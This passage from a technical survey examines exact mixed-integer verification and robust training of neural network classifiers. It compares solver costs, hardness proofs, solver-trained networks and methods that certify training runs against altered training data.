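This bound can be well above the true worst-case loss. For example, a three-class problem might have an input $x$ between −1 and 1 and margins of $1+x$ and $1-x$ against the two rival classes. Both margins have a minimum of 0, so $U$ is log 3, or 1.10. But these minima occur at opposite ends of the interval, and at each end the other margin is 2, so the true worst-case loss is 0.76.

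An option that needs less computation is to solve a single program for the smallest margin against the strongest rival class and compute cross-entropy at the input it returns. Because that input is an allowed perturbation, its loss is a lower bound on the worst-case cross-entropy. With a hinge loss on the same margin, it is the exact worst-case value. There is also some reason to prefer margin-based losses. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, attribute the shortcomings of adversarial training, including its tendency to overfit, to its surrogate loss.

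### What the hardness results cover

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, studied whether a ReLU network has any input that satisfies given linear constraints on its inputs and outputs. They proved the problem NP-complete by turning 3-SAT into a network. 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of clauses, each of which needs at least one of its three parts to be true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU evaluates a clause with parts $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$:

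$$1-\max(0,\;1-q_1-q_2-q_3).$$

The network computes a value for each clause, which is 1 if any part of the clause is true and 0 if none is. It adds these values, so its output equals the number of clauses only at an input that satisfies all of them. A fast method for checking every ReLU network would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly.

Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found that the original construction failed to exclude real inputs between 0 and 1. They repaired it by adding an output, $\max(0,\tfrac12-x)+\max(0,x-\tfrac12)-\tfrac12$, which is zero only at $x=0$ and $x=1$. They also showed that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with one layer and a single output.

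Their proof also shows that the problem takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below some constant, because one linear program settles each on/off pattern. Only unstable neurons count towards that number, so a network with ten of them requires at most 1,024 linear programs, however large the rest of the network is.

The constraints in these proofs are more general than a box around an image. Marro and Lombardi (2023) prove in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* that even deciding whether an adversarial example exists within a given radius is NP-complete, and certifying that none exists is coNP-complete.

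Their main theorem is that finding weights that make a ReLU network robust at even one input is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete. $\Sigma_2^P$ contains the problems that an NP search could solve if it could settle any NP question in a single step, and complexity theorists conjecture that it is strictly harder than NP. The extra difficulty comes from the order of the quantifiers, since there must exist weights such that, for all perturbations, the answer stays the same. If the conjecture is true, robust training would remain hard in the worst case even if every exact solve were instantaneous. The theorem has to restrict which weights are permitted, because a network whose weights are all zero gives the same answer everywhere and is trivially robust.

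The exact training loop avoids this harder problem by solving NP-hard programs and taking gradient steps between them, so it is not guaranteed to reach robust weights even where they exist. The next section describes using a solver to choose the weights, which tackles more of the harder problem.

None of these theorems gives a running time for a particular network. Their proofs use networks built to encode logical formulas, and Marro and Lombardi say they did not consider how likely such networks are to arise naturally. They expect the gap between the two problems to matter in practice, because formulas with the same "exists, for all" structure are much harder for existing solvers than plain satisfiability. But Katz and colleagues, who proved properties of prototype networks for aircraft collision avoidance with 300 ReLUs each, found that their solver could ignore many of the ReLUs during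 its search. The digit network with 121 unstable neurons has more than $10^{36}$ possible on/off patterns, yet Tjeng and colleagues' solver explored about two nodes per image. Even when each program is easy to solve, training can require too much computation if there are enough programs.

### From one second to measured times

A hundred passes over MNIST require solving 54 million programs. At one second per program, solving them one after another takes 625 days. Finishing in a day requires 625 solves per second.

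Tjeng and colleagues measured solve times that can replace the assumed one second. Their program covers all nine rivals at once, so the corresponding count is 6 million solves. The times below are averages per test image at radius 0.1 on a machine with eight CPUs, and they include the time to compute neuron limits. The last column shows each time multiplied by 6 million.

| Training method | ReLUs | Unstable | Seconds per image | 100 passes over MNIST |
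|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and Kolter's relaxation | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 | 244 days |
| PGD | 400 | 55 | 3.7 | 256 days |
| Wong and Kolter's relaxation, scaled up | 48,064 | 312 | 46 | 8.8 years |
| PGD | 4,804 | 546 | 136 | 26 years |
| Semidefinite relaxation | 500 | 298 | 312 | 59 years |

The network in the last row has a single hidden layer of 500 neurons, but 60% of them are unstable and the solver could not rule out any rival class in advance. Its true average time is higher than the reported one because Tjeng and colleagues capped each solve at 1,200 seconds, and 16% of the images reached that limit.

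In the first row, computing the neuron limits took 3.44 seconds per image and solving the program took 0.08 seconds. Without the time spent on limits, 6 million solves would take under six days. For networks like this one, computing the limits faster would help more than speeding up the search.

Tjeng and colleagues took about ten hours to check the 10,000 test images for each of the first two networks, roughly as long as it took to train them on one GPU. Exact training for a hundred passes is equivalent to checking the whole test set 600 times.

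The colour-image network with 107,496 ReLUs took an average of 15 seconds per image, and only 0.31% of the images reached the time limit. The problems were easier than the network's size implies, because under 2% of the neurons were unstable and the bounds eliminated about seven of the nine rival classes. For more than half of the images, the solver never had to branch. The network also misclassifies 73% of unperturbed test images. These images need no search because each is already an adversarial example, so the average time may be lower than it would be for an accurate network.

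Marro and Lombardi provide a second measure of the computation required. They used Tjeng and colleagues' verifier to find the nearest adversarial example for about 2,300 images from each of two datasets, on nine small networks per dataset with roughly 2,000 to 80,000 parameters. Including the attacks and test runs, this took about 45,000 core-hours, or about one per image-network pair. The verifier still failed to prove an optimum for 12% of the digit images and 16% of the colour images. The core-hour figure does not transfer directly to finding the worst input at a fixed radius, which is a different task, but it comes from solves that had to reach an optimum.

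### Why training costs more than testing

All the times Tjeng and colleagues report are for checking whether an adversarial example exists, and the solver can stop as soon as it finds one. Training on exact worst cases requires the solver to continue until it has closed the gap between the best solution it has found and its bound on the optimum.

The difference between finding any adversarial example and finding the worst one matters most early in training. Zhao and Kronqvist (2024), in *A constrained optimization approach to improve robustness of neural networks*, observe that adversarial examples are often easy to find in a sensitive network and become harder to find as it grows more robust. A yes-or-no check of an untrained network may therefore finish quickly. The exact loop cannot stop at the first adversarial example, because that example may not be the worst one.

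Many neurons are probably also unstable early in training, before the network has become robust. The networks in the table had all finished some form of robust training, which Tjeng and colleagues believe makes neurons stable. In the network with 121 unstable neurons, that number jumps as soon as the radius exceeds 0.102, just above the radius used in training.

Each weight update also invalidates the previous proof, so the solver has to start from scratch unless it can reuse earlier solves. Branch-and-bound solvers run mainly on CPUs, while the rest of the training step runs on a GPU that processes a whole batch at once.

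Adding machines speeds up training only up to a point, because the updates must happen in order. With batches of 100 images, a hundred passes take 60,000 updates. Finishing in a day leaves 1.44 seconds per batch, even with a separate machine for every image, and each update must wait for the slowest image in its batch. For the PGD-trained network with 4,804 ReLUs, the solver needed no splitting on at least half of the images, but 1% of all images needed more than 20,000 nodes. A random batch of 100 has about a 63% chance of containing at least one of those. A time limit caps the wait, but the network then trains on an incumbent that may not be the worst input.

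### What exact inputs could add

Counting how often PGD misses an adversarial example is one way to judge whether training on exact worst cases could justify the extra computation. Tjeng and colleagues determined the exact adversarial error of four networks, which is the share of test images that are misclassified somewhere in the box. All four networks had the 4,804-ReLU architecture and were trained with Wong and Kolter's relaxation, each at a different radius.

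| Radius | Error without perturbation | Error found by PGD | Exact error | Earlier proven upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 5.82% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 17.50% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 35.03% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 62.49% |

PGD misses an adversarial example for about one image in 400 at radius 0.1 and for almost one in ten at radius 0.4. It fails most often when the nearest adversarial example lies close to the edge of the box, where few starting points lead to it. More restarts or a better attack would find some of these examples in a fraction of the time a solver takes. Marro and Lombardi combined seven attacks and found adversarial examples that were, on average, only 2% to 5% further away than the nearest ones. A faster setting of the same attacks did about as well and took about eight hours on a desktop computer.

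Exact inputs can therefore help most at large radii. At small radii, a good attack already finds nearly all the errors and mainly lacks the proof. But these errors were counted on finished networks, so we can't tell from them how different the weights would be if training had used exact inputs from the start.

There seems to be no published case of a classifier trained with exact worst inputs throughout, although small examples may exist in neighbouring fields such as verified control or network repair. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018), which introduced the semidefinite relaxation listed in the table of solve times, dismisses exact computation in the inner loop as infeasible. It also explains why exact computation is attractive. Training against an attack minimises only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so it can favour weights that weaken the attack without making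 the network robust.

Zhao and Kronqvist formulate a problem close to the exact one but do not solve it. The goal is to find the smallest change to a trained network's weights that keeps every correctly classified training image correct over its whole box. They call this problem intractable because every box contributes infinitely many constraints. They prove that a suitable finite set of adversarial examples would be enough, because a network that classifies a point correctly by a fixed margin also classifies a small neighbourhood of that point correctly. But the set could be enormous, since covering the box around a 784-pixel image with boxes half as wide takes $2^{784}$ of them. In practice they fine-tune on a small given set of adversarial examples and measure robustness by how often an attack succeeds, which does not rule out adversarial examples that the attack misses.

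A small experiment would be feasible. Ten passes over 1,000 images, with one program per image in each pass, require 10,000 solves. On Tjeng and colleagues' machine, this would take about ten hours at 3.5 seconds per solve, or about 16 days at 136 seconds. Finding the true minimum would lengthen both times, while newer verifiers would shorten them. The most favourable case is fine-tuning a network that already has few unstable neurons. Comparing this with PGD fine-tuning on the same images would directly test whether exact worst-case inputs lead to better weights.

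## Choosing the weights with an exact solver

Unlike the exact training loop, a program that treats the weights as variables can prove that no better weights exist. But it is much larger and harder to solve, even without perturbations.

### Products of unknowns and copies of the network

In a network with one hidden layer, the bilinear products appear in the output layer, where an unknown weight $v$ multiplies an unknown hidden value $h$. A solver can replace each product with a new variable $p$ and linear inequalities. If $v$ lies between −1 and 1 and $h$ between 0 and 1, they are

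$$p\le h,\qquad p\ge -h,\qquad p\le v+(1-h),\qquad p\ge v-(1-h).$$

The inequalities are exact when $h$ is binary, because they force $p=0$ at $h=0$ and $p=v$ at $h=1$. They are loose between those values. For example, with $v=0$ and $h=0.5$, the true product is 0, but the inequalities allow anything from −0.5 to 0.5. If $h$ can take such intermediate values, the solver has to split the ranges of continuous variables into smaller and smaller intervals.

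The product of a weight and a neuron's output can be written exactly with linear constraints if either factor is binary. Replacing the ReLU with a step function makes the output binary. Another option is to keep the ReLU and allow each weight only a few values, which binary variables can encode. A weight from {−1, 0, 1} is the difference of two binaries, and an integer weight between −15 and 15 needs five. Most work on training with solvers uses step functions, often with integer weights, because such networks also suit devices with little memory.

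The examples share the weights, but each has its own hidden values, so the program needs a separate copy of the network for every training example. For a digit classifier with 784 inputs, 16 step neurons and 10 outputs, the numbers are:

| Training images | Weights and offsets | Binaries for neurons | Product variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,730 | 16 | 160 |
| 100 | 12,730 | 1,600 | 16,000 |
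| 60,000 | 12,730 | 960,000 | 9,600,000 |

Verifying this network on one image would take at most 16 neuron binaries. Robust training adds further copies, because each perturbed input that the weights must withstand needs its own.

Finding the weights of a ReLU network with the lowest squared error is NP-hard even when the network has no hidden neurons, as Brand, Ganian and Rocton (2026) recount in *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training*. They give a polynomial-time algorithm for networks of fixed size in which each hidden neuron feeds at most one other neuron. The algorithm does not cover an ordinary ten-class network, because each neuron in the last hidden layer feeds all ten outputs.

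### Networks trained by a solver

In *Optimal training of integer-valued neural networks with mixed integer programming*, Thorbjarnarson and Yorke-Smith (2020) tried three objectives for training networks with 16 hidden step neurons and integer weights. Max-correct counts correct predictions, sat-margin counts outputs that clear a margin of ½, and min-hinge penalises outputs by how far they fall short of that margin. They first trained on 100 MNIST images, with weights from {−1, 0, 1} and a two-hour limit, and averaged the results over five runs. For comparison, they ran gradient descent and two earlier programs by Toro Icarte and colleagues.

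| Method | Test accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Min-hinge | 51.1% | 31 minutes |
| Gradient descent | 43.1% | 17 minutes |
| Sat-margin | 33.9% | 2 hours (limit) |
| Max-correct | 31.3% | 48 minutes |
| Toro Icarte and colleagues' two programs | 10.3% | 2 hours (limit) |

The choice of objective mattered more than how well the network fitted the training images. Max-correct classified 97.8% of the training images correctly but did worse on new images than gradient descent, which had fitted only 70%. Despite the paper's title, the solver's weights are not proven optimal, because the researchers let the solver stop once training accuracy was sure to exceed 90%. They did this partly because they expected truly optimal weights to overfit so little data.

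On Adult, a dataset for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, solving times rose steeply beyond 200 examples. To use 25,000 examples, Thorbjarnarson and Yorke-Smith split them into 250 batches and solved one program per batch. They then averaged the resulting weights, narrowed each weight's permitted range around its average and repeated the process. Test accuracy was 83.8%, compared with 83.7% for stochastic gradient descent and about 76% for always predicting the lower income. Training took more than five hours, compared with about five minutes for stochastic gradient descent. The averaged weights do not solve any of the programs, so they lack the guarantee of optimality that was the reason for using a solver.

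A proven optimum can also be a poor classifier. Kurtz and Bah (2021), in *Efficient and Robust Mixed-Integer Optimization Methods for Training Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, used step neurons with continuous weights. Restricting the weights to between −1 and 1 does not limit what the network can compute, because dividing a neuron's weights and threshold by the same positive number never changes its output. Within a 24-hour limit, they solved the program to optimality for 25 hidden neurons on a breast-cancer dataset with 699 cases and nine attributes. The optimal network classified 69.3% of the test cases correctly, barely more than the 65.5% share of the larger class. When they fixed all the thresholds at zero, the optimal network scored 83.6%. Fixing the thresholds only narrows the choice of networks, so the first network fitted the training data at least as well as the second but did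 worse on new cases. A ReLU network of the same size, trained by gradient descent, reached 91.4%. These figures come from a single split of the data.

To handle more data, Kurtz and Bah grouped similar examples and forced each group to share one pattern of active neurons, so the number of binary variables grows with the number of groups. On 1,797 small digit images, their method reached 76.6% accuracy in 74 minutes with one hidden layer of 100 neurons, while gradient training reached 97.2% in two seconds. With three hidden layers, the method's accuracy fell to 18.3%.

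*Multi-Objective Linear Ensembles for Robust and Sparse Training of Few-Bit Neural Networks* (Bernardelli, Gualandi and colleagues, 2022) reports the best MNIST result among these studies. The method trains a separate network for each pair of classes and classifies images by a vote among the 45 networks. With 40 images per class, each program contains only 80 images. Average accuracy was 68.4% with 10 images per class and 81.8% with 40, and the solver could remove up to 75% of the connections. This is useful when labelled data are scarce, but gradient training on all 60,000 images easily exceeds 97%.

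### Wide margins and guaranteed radii

Bernardelli and colleagues call their networks robust because the objective widens the neurons' margins, meaning the distance between each neuron's input and the point where its output switches. A wide margin makes switching less likely but does not guarantee robustness within any particular perturbation radius.

Suppose a first-layer neuron switches at zero and receives the input $x=(0.6,\,0.2)$. Its margin is 0.8 with weights (1, 1) and 0.6 with weights (1, 0). A perturbation of radius $\varepsilon$ can move the weighted sum by $2\varepsilon$ in the first case but only by $\varepsilon$ in the second. Maximizing the margin would therefore select (1, 1), which is safe only up to radius 0.4, over (1, 0), which is safe up to 0.6.

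Kurtz and Bah also give a formulation that does guarantee a radius. If no allowed perturbation switches any first-layer neuron, the later layers always receive the same input and the prediction cannot change. For a first-layer neuron with weights $w$ and threshold $\lambda$, they require

$$|w\cdot x-\lambda|\;>\;\varepsilon\sum_k|w_k|$$

at each training input $x$. The right-hand side is the largest change that any perturbation in the box can cause, so a single condition covers infinitely many perturbed inputs. In the program, this becomes a pair of linear constraints per neuron and example, with the neuron's binary selecting the side of the threshold.

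The condition is stricter than necessary, since a neuron can often switch without changing the predicted class. It also applies only to the training inputs in the program. Kurtz and Bah solved the program with the grouping method on random batches of 32 or 64 examples, so the guarantee covers only the batch behind the final weights. They tested the networks by shifting every attribute of each test case up or down at random by a fixed amount, which is much weaker than a worst-case attack and doesn't measure certified accuracy. On the breast-cancer data, with shifts of 0.1, the network trained for radius 0.1 scored 95.8%, compared with 95.3% for the one trained without the condition. At a training radius of 0.3, accuracy fell to about 68% even without an attack, close to the accuracy of always predicting the larger class.

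### Fine-tuning with gradient cuts

The condition on the first layer does not carry over to ReLU networks, whose hidden values change with almost any perturbation. For such networks, the fine-tuning problem of Zhao and Kronqvist starts from trained weights $\theta_0$ and can be written as

$$\min_\theta\;\|\theta-\theta_0\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad m_j(x';\theta)>0\;\;\text{for all } x'\in B_\varepsilon(x),\; j\ne y,$$

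for every training example $(x,y)$ that the original network classifies correctly. In the finite version, a chosen set of perturbed inputs replaces the boxes, and the margin must be at least $\delta$ at each of them. The training loss must also not increase.

Their theorem that some finite set is enough assumes bounded weights, so that a single constant $L$ limits how fast any class score can change with the input. The margin can then shrink at a rate of at most $2L$, because the correct class's score can fall while the rival's rises. If the margin is $\delta$ at some point, it therefore stays positive at all points closer than $\delta/(2L)$.

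These neighbourhoods are far smaller than the half-width boxes in the earlier count of $2^{784}$. Zhao and Kronqvist suggest $\delta=0.00001$, which gives a radius of 0.000005 even when $L$ is only 1. Covering the box of radius 0.1 around one MNIST image then takes $20{,}000^{784}$ neighbourhoods. The theorem also assumes that we can solve the finite problem, which is still nonconvex in the weights.

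In practice they use 10 to 50 adversarial examples and an approximate algorithm. Each round has four steps:

1. Replace each margin by its tangent at the current weights $\theta_k$, which gives the linear constraint $m_j(x';\theta_k)+(\theta-\theta_k)^\top\nabla_\theta m_j(x';\theta_k)\ge\delta$. Do the same for the training loss.
2. Find the weights closest to $\theta_0$ that satisfy all the linear constraints collected so far. This is a convex quadratic program.
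3. Test ten candidates, spaced evenly between $\theta_0$ and the solution, and record each one's training loss and how badly it violates the true margin constraints.
4. Add new tangents at the solution and repeat.

At the end, they discard a candidate if another beats it on one measure and at least matches it on the other, then choose among the rest by a weighted sum of the two measures.

The linear constraints, called gradient cuts, can exclude good weights, so they are not cuts in the strict sense. Take a network with one hidden neuron whose margin at a certain adversarial example is $ab-1$, where $a$ and $b$ are positive weights that both start at 0.5. Ignoring $\delta$, the smallest change that corrects the example is to set both weights to 1. The tangent at the starting point requires $a+b\ge 2.5$, which excludes that solution, and the quadratic program returns 1.25 for both. The ten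 candidates partly compensate for this. The candidate 70% of the way from the starting point to the quadratic program's solution has both weights at 1.025, which corrects the example with a change close to the smallest possible.

Zhao and Kronqvist tested the method at radius 0.1 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a ten-class set of small colour photographs. The rows below use the weighting with the highest accuracy under PGD in each case, and arrows show values before and after fine-tuning.

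| Data and network | Adversarial examples | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 40,908 parameters | 10 | 97.81% → 97.68% | 3.74% → 43.56% |
| MNIST, 40,908 parameters | 50 | 97.81% → 97.82% | 3.74% → 62.39% |
| MNIST, 162,710 parameters | 10 | 98.55% → 98.46% | 4.02% → 45.87% |
| MNIST, 162,710 parameters | 50 | 98.55% → 98.46% | 4.02% → 65.94% |
| CIFAR-10, 174,970 parameters | 10 | 82.79% → 82.20% | 30.50% → 36.36% |
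| CIFAR-10, 174,970 parameters | 50 | 82.79% → 82.34% | 30.50% → 43.50% |

The gains on MNIST are large for so few examples. Adding the same number of adversarial examples to ordinary training barely helped, and with 50 of them the larger MNIST network reached only 5.53% accuracy under PGD. But 66% is low for this radius. The network that Wong and Kolter trained for radius 0.1 classifies about 96% of the test images correctly under PGD, and its robustness also comes with proofs. The CIFAR-10 attack took only three steps, and the original network withstood it on 30.5% of the images, so a stronger attack would probably lower both figures.

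None of these percentages is certified accuracy. Certifying the fine-tuned networks would require a separate run of an exact verifier. Stable neurons would make that run easier, but the method does not encourage them.

Fine-tuning is also slow. On a laptop processor, it took up to nine hours for the larger MNIST network and 30 hours for the CIFAR-10 network. With 50 examples and nine rival classes for each, every round adds 450 linear margin constraints, which makes 9,000 after twenty rounds. For the larger MNIST network, solving the quadratic program took 30 seconds in the first round and 51 minutes in the last.

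Training could use an exact verifier to find adversarial examples instead of taking them as given. After each change of weights, the verifier would search every box for a violation and add any it found to the set of examples. If it found none, the network would be certified on all the training images included. This would avoid covering the boxes in advance, but each round would need thousands of exact solves, and the problem of choosing the weights would remain nonconvex.

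### Solving for one layer at a time

Training is much easier when most of the weights stay fixed. If only the last layer can change, the hidden values are constants and the scores are linear in that layer's weights. Finding the best weights is then a least-squares problem for a squared loss and a linear program for a hinge loss, neither of which needs binary variables.

*Training Under Challenge* (Yeganegi, Eamaz and Soltanalian, 2026) uses exact refits of this kind to audit training. If refitting the last layer or another block lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0.4, the loss at the current weights is at least 0.1 above the global minimum. If no refit helps, the weights may still be far from optimal. The paper proves that a ReLU network can reach an exactly optimal last layer infinitely many times during training and still converge to a point that is not globally optimal. In a test on a network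 with a known optimum, the upper bounds on the remaining gap were 1.74 to 3.02 times its true size. This is good evidence for the audit in a controlled setting, but the loss is the ordinary training loss, without perturbations.

Kurtz and Bah tried training networks with a block method. They fix the variables of every other layer, solve for the rest and then swap the two groups. One factor in each product is therefore constant, which makes the products linear. Over ten random splits of the breast-cancer data, the method averaged 93.2% accuracy, compared with 89.1% for a ReLU network trained by gradient descent. On random data, it took about as long as solving the full program.

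A one-layer solve can also include perturbations. With the earlier layers fixed, IBP encloses each hidden value $h_k$ in an interval with centre $c_k$ and half-width $r_k$. If $v_k$ is the difference between the correct class's and a rival's output weights, the smallest value of $\sum_k v_kh_k$ over these intervals is

$$\sum_k\big(v_kc_k-|v_k|\,r_k\big).$$

We can write the requirement that the margin stay positive for every training example and rival class as linear constraints by adding variables to represent the absolute values. Any solution is certified at the stated radius on those examples.

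The solution is optimal only with respect to the IBP intervals, which can be far too wide. In the earlier network with margin $2.5-u_1h_1-u_2h_2$, the IBP intervals allow both hidden values to reach 2 at once. The margin bound is then nonnegative only if $u_1+u_2\le 1.25$, so the smallest sufficient change lowers both weights from 1 to 0.625. But $h_1+h_2$ never exceeds 2 in the real network, so the true margin is nonnegative for any positive weights up to 1.25 each, including the original weights.

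## Certifying a training run against altered data

A solver can also search over possible alterations of the training data while an ordinary training algorithm sets the weights. The aim is a training-run certificate, a proof that no permitted alteration of the data would change a given prediction of the trained model. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2024) argue in *FullCert* that this is harder than verifying a finished network because an attacker can alter many examples at once, and because the analysis has to follow every forward pass, gradient and weight update instead of a single forward pass.

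Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, let the attacker slightly change up to $n$ examples, remove up to $n$, or replace up to $n$ with arbitrary new ones. The removal case also applies when someone asks for their data to be deleted, since a certificate can show that the model would have made the same prediction without it.

The trainer usually has only data that an attacker may already have altered. The certificate still holds if the altered data lie within $\varepsilon$ of the clean data, because the clean data then also lie within $\varepsilon$ of the altered data. A certificate computed around the available data therefore covers the clean data, so training on the clean data would have given the same prediction.

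### Why intervals grow

Most methods first compute a set that contains every weight vector that training could produce, then check whether all the weight vectors in that set give the same prediction on a test input. The set may be larger than necessary, but it never omits a possible weight vector, so the method is sound. The set does not depend on the test input, so it only has to be computed once for the whole test set.

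The simplest such set is an interval for each weight. IBP can carry these intervals through a training step much as it carries neuron limits through a network, but the weight update causes a problem. Take a single weight $w$, one training value $x$ and the loss $\tfrac12(w-x)^2$. With a learning rate of 0.1, the update is

$$w' = w - 0.1\,(w-x).$$

Suppose $x$ is fixed at 0 and $w$ lies between 0 and 1. The true update multiplies $w$ by 0.9, so $w'$ lies between 0 and 0.9. Interval arithmetic first finds that the gradient $w-x$ lies between 0 and 1, then subtracts a tenth of that interval from the interval for $w$ as if the two were unrelated. The result runs from −0.1 to 1 because the calculation pairs the smallest weight with the largest gradient. Each step shrinks the true interval by 10% but widens the computed one by 10%, so after ten steps their widths are 0.35 and 2.59.

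In a real run the weight starts as a single number, and the uncertainty comes from the data. If $x$ can move by up to 0.01 in either direction, the weight is never more than 0.01 from the value it would have with unaltered data, however long training lasts. But interval arithmetic gives a bound of 0.016 after ten steps and about 138 after a hundred.

Lorenz and colleagues show that a weight's interval can never shrink under any gradient method, because subtracting one interval from another adds their widths. In a simplified convex setting, they also find that the usual proof of convergence fails once the interval contains the optimum, since the gradient can then point either way. They recommend taking few, small steps.

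### Two interval methods

FullCert applies interval arithmetic to the forward pass, the loss, the gradients and the update, and also allows perturbed test inputs. Lorenz and colleagues tested it on Two-Moons, a synthetic dataset of two interlocking half-circles, and on the digits 1 and 7 from MNIST. Starting from untrained networks, they certified 75% of test points on Two-Moons at a radius of 0.001 and 60% of the digits at 0.0001, where guessing would get about half right. The digit radius is about a fortieth of one step on a 256-level brightness scale, so it covers only changes too small for an ordinary image file to store. Certified accuracy was higher when they first trained the network on 100 clean examples, but a user would have to be sure those examples were clean.

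Abstract Gradient Training can model an attacker who alters only a limited number of examples. Suppose a batch of four examples gives gradients of 1, 2, 3 and 6 for some weight, and an attacker may remove one of them. The average gradient is 3 with all four examples, about 3.67 without the smallest gradient and 2 without the largest, so it must lie between 2 and 3.67. The method repeats this calculation for every weight. The resulting bounds are sound but loose, because the worst example to remove may differ from weight to weight, while a real attacker must remove the same example for all of them.

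A replacement example could have an arbitrarily large gradient, so the method clips each coordinate of every example's gradient to between $-\kappa$ and $\kappa$. Adding $n$ new examples can then shift the sum of the gradients by at most $n\kappa$ per coordinate. The certificate applies only if the real training run clips its gradients in the same way.

Sosnin and colleagues report that the interval version of Abstract Gradient Training typically increases the computation of ordinary training by less than a factor of two. However, they often needed larger batches or fewer epochs to get meaningful guarantees, and the bounds were weaker for cross-entropy with several classes than for regression or two-class problems.

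### One exact program per update

In the example with a single weight, $w$ appears twice in the update. Interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences as independent, whereas a mixed-integer program represents both with the same variable. MIBP-Cert solves such programs for every update. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2024) introduced it under the name *BiCert*, and the revised version appeared at NeurIPS in 2025.

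The program for one update contains the following constraints:

1. Every training input stays within $\varepsilon$ of its recorded value, and every weight stays within the interval left by the previous update.
2. The forward pass multiplies unknown weights by unknown neuron values, with binary variables for the ReLUs.
3. The hinge loss has a derivative of $-y$ with respect to the output if the margin is at most 1, and zero otherwise. Here $y$ is the label, 1 or −1, and another binary variable records which case applies.
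4. The backward pass multiplies these derivatives by weights and neuron values. A ReLU's binary variable also decides whether a gradient passes through that neuron.
5. Each new weight equals the old weight minus the learning rate times its gradient.

The constraints are bilinear and describe the update exactly for a hinge loss, but other losses require piecewise-linear bounds. The solver minimises and maximises each updated parameter, so a network with 102 parameters needs 204 solves per update. The method keeps only the resulting intervals and builds a new program for the next update.

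After training, the method minimises the difference between two class scores over all the weights in the final intervals. If one class always has the highest score, the method returns that class. Otherwise, it abstains.

Lorenz and colleagues illustrate the gain on a small network with

$$h_1=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,x_1-x_2),\qquad o=-h_1+h_2.$$

The training input is (1, 1) and the radius is 1, so both coordinates range from 0 to 2. Interval bounds give $h_1\le 4$ and $h_2\le 2$, so the output lies between −4 and 2. But $h_2\le x_1\le x_1+x_2=h_1$, so the exact upper bound is 0.

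The tighter bound also narrows the range of possible gradients. With label 1, the hinge loss is $\max(0,\,1-o)$. Under the exact bound, the loss is positive for every permitted input, so its derivative with respect to the output is always −1. Interval bounds allow an output of 2, so the derivative could also be zero. If the network had an output offset, the exact program would determine the offset's update precisely.

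### What the method loses between updates

MIBP-Cert is exact within an update but not over a whole run, because it keeps only an interval for each weight. Suppose that the small network trains only its two output weights, which start at −1 and 1, with a learning rate of 0.1. The new weights are

$$u_1=-1+0.1\,h_1,\qquad u_2=1+0.1\,h_2,$$

and the solver correctly finds that $u_1$ lies between −1 and −0.6 and $u_2$ between 1 and 1.2. Together these intervals allow the pair (−0.6, 1.2), which would require $h_1=4$ and $h_2=2$ for the same training input. No such input exists, since $h_1=4$ only at (2, 2), where $h_2=0$. At the test input (2, 0), where both hidden values are 2, the intervals allow an output of 1.2, although no permitted training input leads to more than 0.8.

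Each new program also lets every example move anywhere within its radius, regardless of how earlier programs altered it. The attacker can therefore in effect alter the same example differently in each epoch, even though a real attacker alters the dataset once, before training.

Lorenz and colleagues argue that exact solutions remove the causes of divergence they had found in FullCert. Their argument concerns an exact certifier, though, and intervals can still grow when the weights interact. Consider three weights with the loss

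$$\tfrac12(w_1^2+w_2^2+w_3^2)+0.8\,(w_1w_2+w_1w_3+w_2w_3).$$

This loss is convex, and gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 converges to zero from every starting point. The first weight's update is $w_1'=0.9w_1-0.08w_2-0.08w_3$, and the other two are analogous. If each weight has an interval of width 1, the exact width after an update is $0.9+0.08+0.08=1.06$. MIBP-Cert's intervals would therefore grow by 6% per step even though every possible run converges. With interval arithmetic, they would grow by 26% per step. Lorenz and colleagues saw no diverging bounds in their experiments, which is encouraging, but those runs were short.

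### Accuracy and time on Two-Moons

The main tests use a network with one hidden layer of 20 neurons, trained on 100 Two-Moons points. Certified accuracy is the share of test points that the network classifies correctly for every permitted alteration of the training data. Abstract Gradient Training here combines IBP with CROWN, a tighter method that bounds neurons by linear functions. The last column averages MIBP-Cert's times for the first five epochs.

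| Radius | FullCert | Abstract Gradient Training | MIBP-Cert | MIBP-Cert, seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83.9% | 83.8% | 83.3% | 19 |
| 0.001 | 82.2% | 82.3% | 82.0% | 54 |
| 0.01 | 71.5% | 69.0% | 81.4% | 156 |

Exact programs bring no gain at the two smaller radii, but at the largest they certify about ten percentage points more than FullCert and twelve more than Abstract Gradient Training. The interval methods take only 0.01 to 0.04 seconds per epoch.

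The comparison at radius 0.01 is imperfect. The FullCert figures come from its own paper, whose experiments also perturb test inputs, so FullCert may have faced a harder task. For Abstract Gradient Training, Lorenz and colleagues trained new models and let the attacker alter every example, which removes the method's advantage of handling attackers who alter only a few. The first version of their paper reported 44.9% for Abstract Gradient Training at this radius, not 69.0%.

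The MIBP-Cert paper also describes its method as much more stable than FullCert, with a standard deviation across random seeds of 0.06 compared with 11.2. But with 200 test points, accuracy changes in steps of half a percentage point, so a nonzero standard deviation can't be as small as 0.06 points. The 0.06 is probably a fraction, meaning six percentage points, which would make MIBP-Cert more stable by a factor of only about two.

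The first version of the paper lists the time for each epoch, which at radius 0.01 rises from 9 seconds in the first epoch to 321 in the fifth and 12,502 in the tenth. The ten epochs take 6.8 hours in total, and the last accounts for half of that. With 100 training points and a batch size of 100, each epoch is a single update, so the 6.8 hours cover ten updates, while one pass over MNIST with the same batch size takes 600 updates.

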